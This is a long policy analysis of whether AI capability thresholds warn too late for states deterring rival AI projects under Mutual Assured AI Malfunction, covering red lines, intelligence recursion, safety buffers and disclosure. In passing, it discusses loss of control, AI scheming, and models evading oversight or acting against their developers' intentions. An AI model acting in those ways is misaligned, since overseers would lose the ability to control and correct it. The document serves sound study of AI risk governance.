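# Model capability thresholds as late signals of a destabilizing AI project

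## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A capability threshold is a measured level of ability in an artificial intelligence (AI) model at which someone has committed to respond, whether by adding safeguards, pausing work or carrying out a threat. AI companies began publishing such thresholds in their safety policies in 2023. Some writers on national security doubt that a government can also use them to tell when a rival state's AI programme has become dangerous. They argue that a model's test scores reveal the danger only after it has arrived. They propose that governments instead watch for the point when AI systems take over the research that produces the next models.

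Nobody has set out this argument in one place. Parts of it appear across a debate about deterrence that began in March 2025. Participants in that debate criticize test scores as late signals, but they seldom use the economists' term "lagging indicator".

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers what states would do if a rival came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might use such a system to build weapons against which a nuclear arsenal gives no protection, or might lose control of it and destroy other states along with itself. Because both outcomes threaten other states' survival, the paper expects those states to sabotage any project that seems headed for either. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

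The sabotage would escalate by steps. Intelligence services would begin by spying on the developers, then covertly spoil training runs or steal model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Open cyberattacks on datacentres and power plants would come next, followed by missile strikes and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think this mutual vulnerability already exists, and that governments can make it more stable by making the sequence of escalating responses known in advance.

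The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation and MAIM relies on pre-emption, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to their critics. States therefore need a sign of when to act. A state under missile attack knows what it is responding to, but a state planning to pre-empt has only its own judgement of how far its rival has got. If it acts too early, it may wreck a datacentre that was running a consumer chatbot and start a needless conflict, and if it acts too late, the rival will already have the advantage.

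In deterrence, such a sign is called a red line, an act or condition that a state says will bring a response. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives three conditions for a good red line: the rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing it, the other side can monitor it, and both can understand it. Hendrycks and Khoja ask for less precision. They point out that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying exactly where the line is, and that no one seems eager to test it. But they agree that a term such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board) would be too vague on its own to influence a rival's behaviour.

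The red line has to identify a destabilizing AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrase throughout without defining it precisely, and MIRI describes it as a project that could upset the balance of power by creating powerful new capabilities. Since they also worry about loss of control, a fuller definition is an AI programme that rival states believe could give its owner dominance or escape its owner's control. The definition includes belief because rivals act on what they think is happening.

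### What a capability threshold is for

Companies wrote most existing thresholds to govern their own conduct. A threshold is usually part of a conditional promise that if a model can do a certain thing, the developer will take certain precautions. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls that ability a "tripwire capability". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveys company safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). According to the December 2025 version, twelve companies had published such policies by then, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds.

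Under OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if, among other possibilities, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The company must have safeguards in place before releasing a model at High, and during development for a model at Critical, even if it plans no release. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their capability thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

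A threshold is only as reliable as the test used to check it. Test results depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and further training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. Careless elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. A model's abilities can also grow after the test, as developers add tools and train it further. To allow for this, a developer can set the alarm to go off below the level of capability it considers dangerous, leaving a margin called a safety buffer.

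Automated AI research is among the abilities that these policies most often cover, along with biological weapons and cyberattack, so there is no sharp line between watching capabilities and watching research. A capability threshold for AI research is based on whether a model *could* do the work, while those who want to watch the process look at whether models *are* doing it, how many are, and how many people are still involved.

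### Leading and lagging indicators

Economists call a statistic a leading indicator if it usually changes before the economy as a whole does, as the number of building permits does, and a lagging indicator if it changes afterward. Unemployment is the standard example of a lagging indicator. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the private body that dates American recessions, puts the low point of the 2007–2009 recession in June 2009. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* notes that unemployment kept rising until October. Anyone who waited for unemployment to fall before calling the recession over would have been at least four months late.

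But the unemployment rate had started rising before the recession began. It went from 4.4 percent in May 2007 to 5.0 percent in December, when economic activity peaked. An indicator leads or lags only relative to a particular event, and the same is true in AI. A test of whether a model can do AI research may come after the company first uses that model internally, but still well before thousands of copies do the research by themselves.

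Officials also take time to announce what the statistics show. NBER's committee waits until it has no doubt, which has taken between four and 21 months. Its fastest announcement came on June 8, 2020, for the peak in February of that year. By then the recession had already reached its low point, in April.

### Two premises

The claim that capability thresholds come too late rests on two premises, and a reader can accept either and reject the other.

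The first premise is that outsiders learn of a model's ability after it is already in use. It depends on internal deployment, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to appear inside companies first, and some never to leave. Companies have a clear incentive to use these systems internally because AI researchers are their scarcest labour. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) likewise predicts that companies with capable AI agents would be strongly motivated to automate their own work. Stix and colleagues admit that outsiders currently know little about how companies use AI internally, which fits the premise but also makes it hard to verify.

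The second premise is that a fixed model matters less to the balance of power than a process that keeps improving models. A fixed model is a single trained model whose weights no longer change, considered apart from the project that may be building its successor. Among such processes, Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and design the next generation, rather than assisting human researchers. Their example is an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times.

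This premise rests on an idea about relative power. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that no discrete threshold gives supremacy to whoever reaches it a week early, and that the gap in capabilities is what matters. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* makes the same point and adds that faster progress can turn a small gap in time into a large gap in ability. The conclusion that any fixed model therefore matters less is a reconstruction from these remarks.

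Some arithmetic shows why the step is tempting. A project's lead is the time a rival would need, at the ordinary pace of progress, to reach the project's current position. If the rival keeps to that pace and the leader advances *s* times as fast, a lead of *L* years becomes *L* + (*s* − 1)*t* after *t* years. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States when they wrote, so *L* is 0.5 in this example. If the leader stops at a fixed model, *s* is zero and the lead is gone in six months. If the leader starts a recursion that speeds progress tenfold, a figure Hendrycks and colleagues use as an illustration, the lead grows to nine and a half years after one year.

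The calculation leaves out much, including the chance that the rival steals the weights or starts its own recursive self-improvement. It also measures the lead in time, which may not match the lead in power, since six months with the right model might be enough to gain a large advantage.

Because of that possibility, the first premise can be true without the second. Suppose a company secretly uses a finished model for half a year, and the model can by itself devise a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. Outsiders learn of the danger too late, as the first premise says, but the second premise is false because the fixed model was the danger all along. The remedy would be to get testers or spies to the model sooner, which wouldn't require finding out who was doing the company's research.

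If every developer published full test results before its staff began to use a model, the first premise would be false, but the second could still be true. Two states might have identical models on the same day, and one might then advance far beyond the other because only it had the chips and the will to set thousands of copies to work on a successor. Test scores would be available promptly but would not measure this difference between the two states.

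Even together, the premises do not show that the research process is a better trigger. Automated research also happens in private, so the argument must also assume that a rival can recognise it from outside and in time.

### Three delays

"Too late" can refer to any of three delays, which the claim tends not to distinguish. To separate them, suppose a model acquires a dangerous ability in January and the company's engineers start using the model in February. A test first detects the ability in April, and the company discloses it in July. By the following January, the state where the company is based has turned the ability into a real advantage over its rivals.

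In this example, five months pass between internal use and disclosure. The length of the delay depends on what companies choose to publish and what others can learn through laws or spying. The closest parallel is the NBER's delay before an announcement, though a company may have motives for silence that a committee of economists does not.

In this case, the model gains the ability three months before the test detects it. The developer doesn't know about it during that time either, so no disclosure law would help. Better elicitation would help, and a safety buffer would make up for some of what elicitation misses.

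The third delay, from ability to a change in power between states, lasts a year. Unlike the first two, it gives a rival time to respond, because an army must still fit the new ability into its weapons and plans. The longer this takes, the more useful a late test result is. In the example, the rival learns of the ability in July and has six months to respond. If the shift in power had come in June, the same test and disclosure would have given no warning.

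A capability threshold fails as a warning when a rival needs more time to act than remains between disclosure and the shift in power. Evidence that companies keep models to themselves for months only partly shows that this would happen.

### Four positions

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tie their threats to the research process, above all to huge numbers of AI systems developing the next generation on their own. Company safety policies and the Carnegie Endowment's if-then commitments rest on the view that tests can catch a dangerous ability early enough to act on it. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacentres. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that rivals could see one another's progress clearly enough for a line to work, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the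 same doubt.

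## The case for watching the research process instead of the model

The fullest argument for watching a rival's research rather than its models comes from Hendrycks and colleagues and from Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to critics six months later. They reason that states fear falling far behind a rival in AI more than they fear any fixed level of ability. How far a state falls behind depends on how fast each side improves, and an intelligence recursion could make one side improve much faster than the other. On this view, states should deter the recursion. Neither text sets out these steps in quite this order.

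### The gap between states

States have no world government to protect them, so they look after their own security, partly by watching how their power compares with their rivals'. Hendrycks and colleagues apply this old idea from international relations to AI, writing that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities".

The paper describes two degrees of harm that such a disadvantage could bring. Under "subnuclear dominance", the leading state could subdue its rivals while their nuclear arsenals still worked, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure in a single attack. Under a "strategic monopoly", those arsenals would no longer protect the rivals, because the leader could find every submarine and mobile launcher or shoot down whatever they fired. The paper presents both as possibilities and gives no probabilities. Delaney estimates a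 chance of about 70 percent that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. Delaney's main reason for doubt is that it would be difficult to disable a whole nuclear arsenal before its owner noticed.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the speed at which the leading state could invent and field new weapons matters more than any single weapon. Pimpale (2026) gives a concrete version of this worry in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. According to the text on the Foundation for American Innovation's site, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A state with that advantage could quickly build what it needs for a disarming nuclear strike, while weaker states struggled to build countermeasures in time. The danger comes from the gap between the two sides, because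 defenders could afford their countermeasures too if costs fell tenfold for everyone.

Two readers defended MAIM in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's essay. One argued that the danger lies in the gap between states, and that neither side would have much reason for sabotage if everyone could be confident the gap would stay small.

The same commenter suggests that stealing a rival's model weights is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Someone who fears that gap would expect the theft to reduce tensions, while someone who fears an absolute level of ability would expect it to increase the danger, since two states would then hold the dangerous model instead of one.

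### What a recursion does to the pace

Wildeford and Delaney objected that the United States and China were only months apart in AI, so a decisive advantage was hard to imagine. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that automated its AI research could scale it up enough to leap ahead to superintelligence. The small gap in 2025 is weak evidence against this, because people were still doing the research in both countries.

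TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed that accompanied the original paper, describes the result as an "expanding lead" and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only about four years. Soviet scientists were catching up with a weapon that already existed, whereas a state that fell behind in a recursion would be chasing a rival that kept getting further ahead.

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that a machine with human abilities would soon surpass people, and the mathematician I. J. Good later described a machine that redesigns itself in rapid cycles. Hendrycks and colleagues replace Good's single machine with a population of AI systems. Someone monitoring such a project who tested one system would learn what it can do, but not how many others there are or what they are working on.

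The paper gives the example of a world-class AI researcher working at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Together, the copies would do a million years of one person's work every year, though the paper does not calculate this total. It uses a much smaller figure for overall progress: even if the recursion sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

All of these numbers are assumptions, and so is the existence of the world-class AI researcher. The paper ties the factor of 100 loosely to the AI systems of early 2025, which produced text and code much faster than people, but it cites no measurement of research speed. It uses 10,000 copies as an example without estimating how many chips they would need. It doesn't derive the tenfold speedup from the other figures either, and the word "only" marks that number as a deliberately cautious guess.

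The estimate of a tenfold speedup is very cautious. If a company had 1,000 human researchers, a number chosen here for convenience, the copies would multiply its research labour about a thousandfold. A tenfold speedup would then mean that progress rose only with the cube root of labour. Limited computing power explains part of that shortfall. In their chapter on chips, Hendrycks and colleagues call computing power the dominant factor in AI performance and cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the two. Adding researchers doesn't add chips, so many of the copies would have to wait for computing power to run their experiments, and the copies themselves would use some of it.

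It is also unclear whether the speedup would last. A recursion becomes what Good called an intelligence explosion only if each round of improvement comes quickly and the gains do not soon level off. But the authors think a leader could outpace its rivals without an explosion, and that such a lead might last for years.

Hendrycks and Khoja add evidence about what the companies intend. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can help make smarter ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI speaks of doing a decade's research in a year, or even a month. Both remarks are about what might happen, so they are poor evidence that a recursion would work. Hendrycks and Khoja use them to argue that a government cannot rest its security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

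That makes the argument easier to defend, since a rival only has to believe in the speedup enough to fear it, but it also makes the argument depend on what foreign officials believe. Delaney notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem sceptical that language models will lead to superintelligence. Officials who share that view might watch a recursion begin and see no reason to act.

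### Why a finished model would be a late sign

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage soon after it begins research at machine speed. They also write that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, although some critics expect days or weeks. In either case, the gap widens during the recursion, before superintelligence arrives. A test that detected only superintelligence, or a weapon that only a superintelligence could design, would therefore give warning after most of the time to act had passed. A rival that noticed the recursion as it began would still have nearly all of that time.

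Some capability thresholds would lag in this way more than others. A good test of research ability, unlike a test for superintelligence, could raise the alarm before the recursion started. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves include fully autonomous AI research in a short list of capabilities that should guide policy. But such a test could also raise a false alarm, because a company whose model passes might lack the chips to run many copies, or might decide to keep people in charge of the work.

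### Deterring an activity

The other commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, who refers to the MAIM paper's authors as "we", responds to the charge that AI development offers no clear red lines. The commenter argues that one such line is an *application* of AI, the use of thousands of AI systems to do fully automated AI research. This research would probably last for months, and rivals could notice and disrupt it.

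The word "application" means that the line depends on what people do with a model. They might use the same weights to answer customers' questions in one datacentre and to design the model's successor in another, and only the second use would cross the line. The March paper is less explicit. The red line that Hendrycks and colleagues describe there is a ban on publishing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists, though they do name deterrence as the answer to a recursion that escapes control. Hendrycks and Khoja later settle the matter by calling a recursion "a specific activity worth deterring" and saying that disrupting one would clearly be warranted.

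Hendrycks and colleagues also see a benefit in tying threats to a particular activity. Even a state determined to build superintelligence would have to weigh the added risk of sabotage when choosing its methods, and might choose safer ones. Ordinary uses of AI would remain permitted, as would research in which AI systems assist people. To help states distinguish permitted work from prohibited work, they suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would read a facility's code and commands and report only whether it was complying, though they call this idea speculative.

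Their description of how developers train models supports another argument, which they don't make. Developers process an enormous amount of text on tens of thousands of chips, they write, and find out months later what new abilities have emerged. A company could therefore pass a capability threshold without meaning to, and a threat can't deter someone from doing something by accident. Assigning thousands of AI systems to design their successor without supervision looks more like a decision, which a threat can influence. This argument holds only if there is a moment of decision, which critics of the recursion red line doubt.

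### Why they reject AGI and voluntary pauses

Hendrycks and colleagues reject "AGI" as a trigger, though companies and governments already use the term, because people mean different things by it and because AI systems acquire abilities in an uneven order. In 2024, models could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the letter r in "strawberry". An AI might automate much of the economy before it learns to fold clothes. A state that had promised to act on AGI could then argue for years about whether AGI had arrived, while the system in question was already a threat to national security.

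The authors name three capabilities that they think should guide policy instead of AGI: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research. So they don't object to capability thresholds in general, and their proposed ban on releasing AI models with expert-level virology skills relies on one. A threshold fits the threat of terrorism because a terrorist group needs only enough ability to make a pathogen, whether or not somebody else has a better model. Between superpowers, the authors think what matters is how capable each side's AI is relative to the other's.

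They object more strongly to the proposal that the major powers should pause once a test finds a hazardous ability, such as hacking or operating autonomously. They reject its supporters' assumption that everyone would stop when a model crossed the threshold. Armed forces want these abilities, so a general would take a test result meant to bring restraint as a sign that the project was succeeding. States also could not verify that others had stopped. Each would suspect the others of working in secret and would carry on, and some would go on to attempt a recursion.

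This is a strong objection to voluntary pauses, but it has little to do with whether tests come too late. Even if the test in this story worked perfectly and on time, the pause would still fail because nothing would enforce it. A voluntary promise not to start a recursion would be just as weak, as the paper's prediction implies. A state could also back a capability threshold with the same threat of sabotage that MAIM attaches to a recursion.

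Even so, the point about armed forces suggests a different problem with using hacking ability as a trigger for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues urge states to bring AI into offensive cyber operations, and MAIM depends on states being ready to launch cyberattacks on one another's AI projects. A test for dangerous hacking ability would therefore flag programmes that Hendrycks and colleagues regard as a normal part of military strength. A rival couldn't tell from the result which of those programmes were bids for dominance.

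### Losing control

The argument for fearing a recursion rests partly on who gets ahead and partly on the risk that the people running it may lose control of what it produces. In the scenario that TIME published, China reaches the edge of recursively improving superintelligence first, and the threat to the United States is existential whether or not Beijing keeps control. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a country's allies would have grounds for alarm. Allies might welcome a friendly state's lead, but they would not be safe from a system that no state controlled.

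Hendrycks and colleagues think that if people start a recursion at full speed with the best safeguards now available, loss of control is "highly likely and the default". The first generation of AI systems doing the research would need to be trustworthy, and the methods for making them trustworthy are only moderately reliable. Nobody could test the later stages at full scale without risking the loss of control that the test was meant to study. The systems would also keep changing, so their safeguards would have to change just as fast. Thorough human review would help, but it would slow the systems to human speed and give up most of the advantage the state wanted from the recursion.

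The authors contrast a fixed model with a process most plainly in this discussion, rather than in the chapter on deterrence. They write that steering an evolving collective of AI agents is qualitatively different from controlling one fixed AI. A developer can look for a technical method that works for a single model, but a recursion needs continual management, more like keeping a large institution true to its purpose. The authors still think that one powerful system could cause a catastrophe if somebody released it without safeguards, but they treat that mainly as a reason to keep such systems away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

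Rivalry makes the danger worse. When Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable in the first atomic test, Compton set the limit at three in a million. "Superintelligence Strategy" warns that officials in an AI race might accept a chance of disaster above ten percent if they thought they would otherwise lose. If several states each took that gamble, the total risk would climb even if none of them pulled ahead.

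The two reasons for alarm don't always call for the same response. A state that is behind can narrow the gap by stealing the leader's weights, but the theft may increase the danger of losing control, because a second state can then attempt recursive self-improvement. Sabotage that stops the work would address both concerns.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will end with slower research under shared supervision. In their conclusion, they accept that a recursion might eventually go ahead if it is slow, several states oversee it with a low tolerance for risk, and those states have agreed how to share the benefits. A rival applying their argument would therefore need to find out whether AI systems were doing the research, how fast it was moving, and who was overseeing it.

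## The case that capability thresholds can warn in time

The main reply to the claim that capability thresholds come too late is that AI systems must be able to do a company's research before they can take it over. Anyone who tested the first capable model straight away would have a warning before the recursion began, however fast it then ran. Hendrycks and colleagues concede part of this by putting autonomous AI research on their own short list of capabilities to watch.

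### Ability comes before the recursion

Three months before MAIM appeared, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six abilities that should trigger burdensome precautions. Four concern weapons and cyberattacks, one concerns mass persuasion, and the last is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up.

Karnofsky feared the same widening gap that worries Hendrycks and Khoja. He thought a model that could stand in for a top research team, which had at most a few hundred people, might add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands more, but his response was to test models for this ability. Someone can therefore accept all the beliefs about relative power behind MAIM and still prefer a threshold.

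Karnofsky leaves the argument about timing implicit, but it is easy to reconstruct. After training a model that can do AI research, a company still has to find the chips to run thousands of copies, build software that lets them work together, and decide to let them work on a successor without supervision. If these steps take four months, a test at the end of the first month leaves three months of warning. The threshold warns too late only if the company sets the copies to work before testing, or if the test misses the ability.

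Careless elicitation often makes tests miss capabilities, but it should be less of a problem when the capability is AI research, because the developer is the one most eager for the model's help. With biological weapons, a terrorist group might work harder than the evaluators to get help out of a model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly says that Google doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it can judge its models partly by how much they speed up its own work. That evidence ought to be good, though Google can collect it only after its staff have begun using the model.

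The argument is weaker if no single model ever crosses a clear line. Google expects faster research to come more from systems of models built into its working methods than from any model alone, so testing one model could miss what the whole system can do. People may also hand research over piece by piece, in which case a test of whether AI can do all of the work would give a warning only after AI had been doing most of it. Karnofsky allows for this by also counting a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, whatever causes it, but a company can measure acceleration only once it is under way. The threshold has to be set at some lesser ability to give an earlier warning.

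### Setting the alarm early

Company policies that contain thresholds mostly follow a pattern that the Carnegie Endowment's paper, also by Karnofsky, calls an if-then commitment. The developer names the precautions that a capability would require and promises to delay its work if they are not ready. The paper's main example is a model that can advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably keep such advice from determined users, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that can't do this shouldn't keep the model at all.

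That last condition means the warning has to come early, because a developer can't promise never to possess an unprotected model and then wait until after training to find out what the model can do. Karnofsky therefore expects developers to pause once there are warning signs that the ability is near. Sceptics who think the ability is decades away can accept such a commitment too, because they expect it to require little beyond testing. Karnofsky has a stake in how these policies fare. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through the marriage, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

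Much of the early warning comes from using easy tests. Evaluators cannot run the decisive experiment, which would be asking novices to make and release a weapon, so they set models simpler tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails these tasks is unlikely to give competent advice on weapons, but passing them doesn't show that it can. A company that acts when a model passes will therefore usually act before the danger is real, though it will sometimes take expensive precautions that were unnecessary.

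Easy tests stop being useful once every new model passes them. Karnofsky would supplement them with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run within about a year. In one, a model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still pose no danger in the real world, but evaluators would have no practical way to show that. Karnofsky thinks the developer should therefore assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly.

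Under this rule, the warning comes when the developer can no longer rule the ability out, which may be well before anyone can prove it. OpenAI acted this way with Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced tighter controls because the company could not rule out the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that level weeks later.

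A buffer also has to cover the time between tests. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's early policies included a sixfold buffer and a full round of tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Suppose models become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and the company sets its alarm at 100. A test at 99 units finds nothing. The next test, at 396 units, sets off the alarm, and effective compute would still have to grow by about half before the models become dangerous.

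How much time that leaves depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a figure Anthropic uses as an illustration, the company has about ten weeks. If AI systems have doubled that pace, to 81-fold growth a year, it has about five. A buffer that looks long enough beforehand would therefore shrink during a recursion, so an alarm for AI research needs to go off before one starts. Google's policy allows for more frequent tests or an earlier alarm if faster progress makes the buffer too small. Anthropic dropped its fixed buffer in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was not yet good enough to set a precise figure.

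### Lesser abilities as early signs

*Precursory Capabilities* (2025), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, proposes a more closely spaced series of warnings. It defines a precursory capability as a smaller skill that a model needs in order to do something dangerous. A developer can arrange these skills on a scale from basic to catastrophic and see how far a model has progressed. For AI research, the scale might run from fixing faulty code, to diagnosing a failed training run, to choosing which experiments deserve the computing power. This example is illustrative; the paper's own example concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

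The method depends on knowing which skills are indispensable. In rejecting AGI as a trigger, Hendrycks and colleagues stress that AI systems learn skills in an uneven order. A model might do research well while lacking some skill that every human researcher has, and a developer waiting for that skill would get no warning. Fixing faulty code is probably indispensable, but so many models can do it that an alarm based on it would be uninformative.

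Karnofsky suggests that the ability to do AI research may be an early sign of other abilities. AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own work, AI experiments give quick results, and little of the work requires physical presence. Models may therefore learn to do AI research before they can do research in robotics or surveillance. If so, a state that fears what a rival's AI might invent for the rival's army would get earlier warning from a test of AI research than from a test of weapons design.

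### How companies apply the idea

In its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to test often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. Google's current version places "alert thresholds" slightly below each critical level, to catch a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. Google also tracks some lower levels of ability, including the point at which it can no longer rule out that a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. After each further round of training, the company checks whether the model has improved enough to need another full assessment. But it requires the first full assessment only before a model is released outside the company, and staff may have been using the model for some time by then.

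OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is stricter at its highest level, since its rules for Critical models apply during development. After the Astra finding, OpenAI stopped any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. This stage of training rewards successful behaviour. A separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face contributed to that decision, so the threshold was not the only cause. Still, a test result helped lead OpenAI to slow its own project before the public could use the model.

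OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* has since suggested an earlier check, recommending that developers be required to document the risks and safeguards before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Other companies are less specific about when they will test their models. According to METR, nine of the twelve published policies cover how often to test, and the exceptions are those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA.

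Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must cover any internal model it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If it finds that an internal model significantly raises the risk from automated research or from an AI acting against its developers' intentions, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The activity that Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter is therefore already a reason for disclosure under the policy, as is the ability that makes it possible.

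Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcome the coverage of internal models and think no other leading company explains its decisions in such a structured way. But they point out that Anthropic decides what to redact and in effect assesses its own work.

### Repeating and comparing results

Evaluators can run the same test on each new model, and a second team can check the result. OpenAI rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, High for hacking and then rated Astra Critical on the same scale, so readers can see the change without knowing anything about the tests. Publishing the tests is riskier than publishing the ratings, because the answers may end up in the next model's training data and the model could then pass from memory.

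Companies are harder to compare because each chooses its own tests. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes a common measure, perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a body of text. Developers can measure it during the first long stage of training, before they turn the model into a useful assistant or researcher. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures as a first step, although competitors can use them to see where the company stands.

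Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. Under the proposal, companies would agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Such a measure would apply "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process", so nobody would have to establish whether people or AI systems had done the research.

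Davidmanheim (2026) raised a difficulty the same day in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total error of 700. If one splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their errors per token are 0.7 and 0.5, and the second seems well past a limit that the first has only just reached. Companies could remove this difference by measuring error per character on the same text, but they would have to agree on that first.

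Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders took up the idea of shared limits in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the plan would require companies to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

### What a rival state can learn

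The same test result can be an early signal for a company's safety team and a late one for a foreign government that first studies the model when it goes on sale. The company's own government can sometimes get the result early. For example, Google aims to inform the appropriate authorities when a model reaches a critical level and poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety.

Apollo Research wants developers to report precursory capabilities to government AI safety institutes as soon as they find them. The institutes would guard the information more closely as a model came closer to dangerous capabilities, classify it if necessary, and alert only counterparts that could keep it secure. This would give allies good warning but hide the most important results from the rival state whose reaction matters most for MAIM.

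Published reports also inform rivals, though unevenly. A Chinese official can read the unredacted parts of Anthropic's risk reports, but American officials learn nothing about Chinese projects from the policies METR surveyed, because none of the twelve companies is Chinese.

A threat of sabotage could make companies less open. Williams and Freund explain that under Anthropic's earlier policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could commit the company to very costly precautions or even a pause, so it had a reason not to declare one. Anthropic cited this problem when it loosened the policy in February 2026. A company that expected a declaration to bring cyberattacks or missiles would have a far stronger reason to keep quiet, or to test so half-heartedly that the model appeared to fall short of the threshold. A foreign government reading the company's report might not be able to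 tell a half-hearted test from a careful one.

A rival could still get the results early by spying, which MAIM expects states to do anyway, or through an agreement that lets its inspectors repeat the tests. A rival with neither may well learn too late that a model has crossed a threshold, but the delay would come from its lack of access and wouldn't show that capability is the wrong thing to measure.

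If the rival has to rely on published reports, its warning time depends on how long the company takes to get from its first capable model to a recursion. In the earlier example, where that gap was four months, a company that tested the model at the end of the first month and published 30 days later would give its rival about two months of warning. If the gap were two months, the report would come out just as the recursion began.

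## The case for an earlier line, and the doubt that any line will work

A government that cannot count on seeing a rival's test results in time might look for a sign that appears before there is a model to test. In MIRI's critique of MAIM, David Abecassis suggests drawing the red line at the making of advanced chips or at their concentration in datacentres, because a project has to gather a great many of them before it can train a dangerous model. Wildeford and Delaney, and three analysts at the research organisation RAND, doubt that a state could find any point in a rival's progress clear enough to justify an attack.

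### Why the start of a recursion may be too late

Abecassis accepts MAIM's premise but disagrees about when states should intervene. Abecassis writes that responding once AI systems capable of a recursion are at work is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". By then a project may be close to a decisive advantage, because systems that wrote ordinary software last week could be designing a cyberweapon against a nuclear arsenal this week. Abecassis doubts that any rival state could notice the change and act quickly enough.

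Part of the dispute is about speed. Abecassis notes that some people expect a recursion to run too fast for anyone to identify it and respond, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja rely on projections of months to years. The two sides are now close, since Scher, Abecassis and colleagues also speak of months or a few years in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models several years of progress arriving within one, though it warns that its results depend heavily on guesswork. Even months may be too short. If a recursion took six months, and a rival needed three to confirm it and one to decide how to respond, only two would remain for a sabotage campaign that is meant to start gently.

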